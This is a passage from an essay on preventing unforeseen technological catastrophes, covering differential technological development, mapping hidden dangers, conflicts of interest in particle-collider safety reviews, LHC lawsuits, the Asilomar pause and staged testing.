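A warning sign can be valuable even if it is usually a false alarm. Suppose one invention in 10,000 is a black ball, and the sign appears in nine in ten black balls but also in one in a hundred other inventions. Among 10,000 inventions, about 101 will show the sign, and on average 0.9 of those will be black balls. An invention with the sign is therefore more than 99 per cent likely to be harmless, and banning all such inventions would waste many good ones. But if a society gave exceptional scrutiny to the roughly 1 per cent of inventions that show the sign, it would examine 90 per cent of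 the black balls.

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development also depends on such clues. The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Even if people eventually invent everything possible, the order matters, because a defense is much more useful if it arrives before the threat. He suggests, for instance, discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and speeding up the development of better monitoring for disease outbreaks.

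Bostrom argues that scientists whose work affects when a discovery happens could delay it by stopping, and that even a month might matter if defenses are on the way. This is his reply to scientists who sometimes say that if they do not develop something, somebody else will. He adds that if their work made no difference to the timing, it would be a waste of time and money, which is also a reason to stop.

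The principle is harder to apply to type-0 vulnerabilities because the dangerous technology looks beneficial. In 1930, anyone sorting refrigerants into harmful and helpful ones would have sped up chlorofluorocarbons and slowed down ammonia. But people can speed up the sciences that expose hidden dangers. If chemists had understood the stratosphere by 1950, they might have recognized the threat to ozone two decades earlier, before most of the production. Physicists exploded an atomic bomb in air, which is mostly nitrogen, before they had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Measuring first would have been safer, though the war made that difficult.

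### Can a map show a hidden danger?

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too easily on controlling invention. He sees little sense in treating discovery as nearly random and then building a surveillance system to handle the results. He would rather identify the devastating technologies in advance and avoid inventing them.

He borrows the "tech tree" from strategy games, where it shows players which inventions lead to which others. A real version would map how possible technologies depend on one another, including some that nobody has built but that known physics allows. Researchers would then analyze each branch for threats to civilization. They could draw on expert surveys, patent records and computer models that combine uncertain and conflicting criteria.

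Ćirković compares the people who would use this map to car mechanics. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, and no mechanic knows the full specification of each. Good mechanics still find the fault because they know roughly which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. A weakness of the analogy is that mechanics learn this from thousands of broken cars, while nobody has a broken civilization to learn from.

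Ćirković considers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map, since a technology that nobody has predicted is probably only loosely connected to existing knowledge. He answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no airplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković accepts that such examples do not prove that mapping is feasible, but he puts the burden of proof on the skeptics.

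He discusses the other three types of vulnerability by name but not type-0, which is the hardest test for his proposal. A map contains the errors of the people who draw it. In 1953, the best nuclear physicists in the United States would have marked lithium-7 as inactive in a hydrogen bomb, so the map would have shown the Castle Bravo test to be as safe as they had calculated.

A map might work better when a danger is missed only because the relevant knowledge is scattered across fields, as it was with mirror bacteria. Having to list everything a mirror cell might affect would have given mapmakers a reason to ask immunologists and ecologists as well as synthetic biologists.

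Marking unknowns could also help. A map from 1935 could not have shown the chlorine cycle that destroys ozone, but it could have marked the final destination of chlorofluorocarbons as unknown. Such a gap is not evidence of danger, but it can help a government decide which measurements to fund before an industry grows a thousandfold.

A successful map would itself be dangerous, because a list of black balls and the steps leading to each is what someone who wanted to destroy civilization would look for. Its makers would have to decide who could see it, and restricting access would leave fewer people able to correct its mistakes.

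### Who reviews the experiment

Someone still has to judge each experiment, and the people who understand it best often want it to go ahead. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson examines who wrote the safety reports on particle colliders. He says that three of the four people who wrote the main RHIC report planned to do experiments there and later did so. Scientists at CERN, which was planning a collider open to the same objection, wrote the other report. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC in 2008 came from CERN's theory division.

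That group relied on a study of black holes by Giddings and Mangano, and Mangano was a member of the group. Giddings did not work for CERN when he wrote the study, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position, which he held in 2009. Johnson remarks that a drug company would cause a huge scandal if it tried to sell a medicine on the basis of a safety review like this.

He also shows how the conclusions became more confident as they moved up the organization, although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group relied on their work and wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's report as "proof".

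A conflict of interest does not make the physics wrong. Giddings and Mangano published their calculations, and the ages of the white dwarfs they used as evidence don't depend on anyone's interests. But a conflict of interest might affect which assumptions physicists question and when they stop looking for errors, and a type-0 danger could escape notice as a result.

Independent reviewers are hard to find in a small field. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Johnson reports that the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed a "blue team" to assess the danger as objectively as possible and a "red team" to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and wanted people to agree on the acceptable level of risk well before anyone built a machine that had to meet it.

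A red team seems especially suited to finding hidden risks, because its members succeed by finding what everyone else has missed. It would produce many false alarms, which somebody would have to judge. It might also share the blue team's training, and so its blind spots. Including members from neighboring fields would help reduce those blind spots, even if they needed months to learn the subject.

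### Taking the experiment to court

Courts are independent of physics laboratories, and opponents of the LHC took their case to several. A Swiss court dismissed a suit in 2008 because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the argument about RHIC, sued the US Department of Energy with a co-plaintiff. The judge accepted that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" but dismissed the case because the American role was too small to give her jurisdiction. When Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

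He argues that American courts can stop an activity because of a small risk to life. In a 1946 case, a railroad in Kentucky feared that a coal mine would cause a landslide onto its trains. The appeals court thought the odds were probably against a disaster, but sided with the railroad, declaring that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would forbid almost everything.

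A judge who tried to weigh the odds would soon run into trouble. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, attempted a cost-benefit analysis of RHIC in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which Johnson discusses in detail. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe in each of ten years, $2.1 billion in benefits from research and $1.7 billion in costs:

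$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10⁻⁶ × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

Posner concluded that the collider was probably not worth the risk. But he said he had plucked the yearly research benefit of $250 million "out of the air". Johnson raised it to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. Because such small changes reverse the result, the method cannot settle a lawsuit.

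The usual rules for expert evidence also fail here. American judges ask whether anyone can test a theory, but the plaintiffs are suing to prevent the test. Judges also ask whether other experts accept the theory, when the plaintiffs argue that those experts are wrong.

Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine the people and the process instead of the physics. He proposes four questions:

- Is the underlying theory new or changing quickly?
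- How likely is it that the safety study contains mistakes?
- Could group pressure, tight schedules or money already spent have led honest people to overlook a danger?
- Do the reviewers have something to gain?

Courts are good at investigating such matters because they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. He thinks CERN would do badly on all four. For example, he notes that physicists had replaced their main argument against black holes twice within a decade. That could mean the theory was unreliable, but it could also mean that people were checking the arguments and improving them.

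These questions help a judge estimate how likely a safety argument is to be flawed, but the model-error calculation also requires the chance of disaster if it is flawed. A biased and hasty review of a pencil factory would fail all four tests, even though the factory would not endanger the world. Johnson himself warns that if courts stopped every project too complicated for them to understand, frivolous objectors could halt any advanced research.

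Courts also cannot act until somebody sues. People could sue over strangelets and black holes because physicists had discussed those risks in public. Nobody could have sued in 1950 over the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, because nobody yet suspected it.

### The pause at Asilomar

Scientists have occasionally stopped their own experiments. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumors in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

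In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that some experiments should wait. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

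The pause met Bostrom's condition that careless actors not rush in after the careful one. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, their leaders knew each other, and the delay was short enough for competitors to tolerate. Far more people can do such experiments today, so a similar appeal would be more vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse.

Asilomar is weaker evidence that a pause can prevent a catastrophe. The experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so there was probably no catastrophe to prevent. Most of the people who set the rules also hoped to do the research, and the later collider reviews had the same conflict of interest. But they raised the alarm against their own interests and before anyone had been harmed. They met because they had noticed a possible danger, so a type-0 danger that nobody suspected would not have led to a meeting.

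### Testing in stages

A cautious laboratory can start small, check for problems and expand only if it finds none. Engineers do this routinely. Its great advantage is that they do not need to know in advance what might go wrong. Whether it works against a type-0 danger depends on how the harm grows.

| How the harm grows | What a small test would show |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount used | A small harm, if people look in the right place and can measure it |
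| Only above a threshold, like the fire on Nielsen's magnesium planet | Nothing, until a test crosses the threshold and the fire spreads |
| By copying itself, like a mirror bacterium that can survive outdoors | The danger, but an outdoor test could itself be the catastrophe |
| After a long delay, like ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons | Nothing, unless the test lasts longer than the delay |
| Through a rare random event | Usually nothing |

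A small trial may reveal little about the risk of a full program. Suppose a collider's full program carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying the Earth, spread evenly over all its collisions. A trial run with a hundredth of the collisions has about a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, which nobody would survive to learn from. The trial will almost certainly end safely, and physicists will learn almost nothing from that about the risk of the other 99 per cent of collisions.

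CERN restarted the LHC in stages in 2009, after an electrical fault had badly damaged it the year before. The first physics runs were to use beams of 3.5 trillion electron volts, half the design energy. This was a sensible way to protect the magnets, but it would not have revealed a danger that arises only at higher energies. If black holes could form only in collisions above 10 trillion electron volts, two such beams would never have produced one, because their collisions reach only 7 trillion.

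Johnson points out that even running a collider at full energy for years without incident would not strictly prove it safe. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who opposed the LHC, calculated that a black hole might take slightly more than five years to destroy the Earth. Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, judged his argument invalid. The LHC first ran close to its design energy in 2015, so the time Rössler calculated has passed, but a real hazard could take that long or longer to cause harm.

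A better approach is often to test one part of the feared process in a form that cannot spread. The Oak Ridge measurements of nitrogen fusion did this, as do experiments that expose immune cells to mirror-image molecules. Such tests work even for hazards that spread on their own or appear only past a threshold, but someone must first suspect that the process is dangerous.

Ćirković suggests in a note that people could eventually test risky technologies far from Earth, where even an unsuspected danger might do only local damage. As long as nobody brought the results back too soon, distance would protect Earth from a burning planet, a runaway microbe or a growing strangelet, but not from vacuum decay. He admits that settling space is not a near-term prospect.
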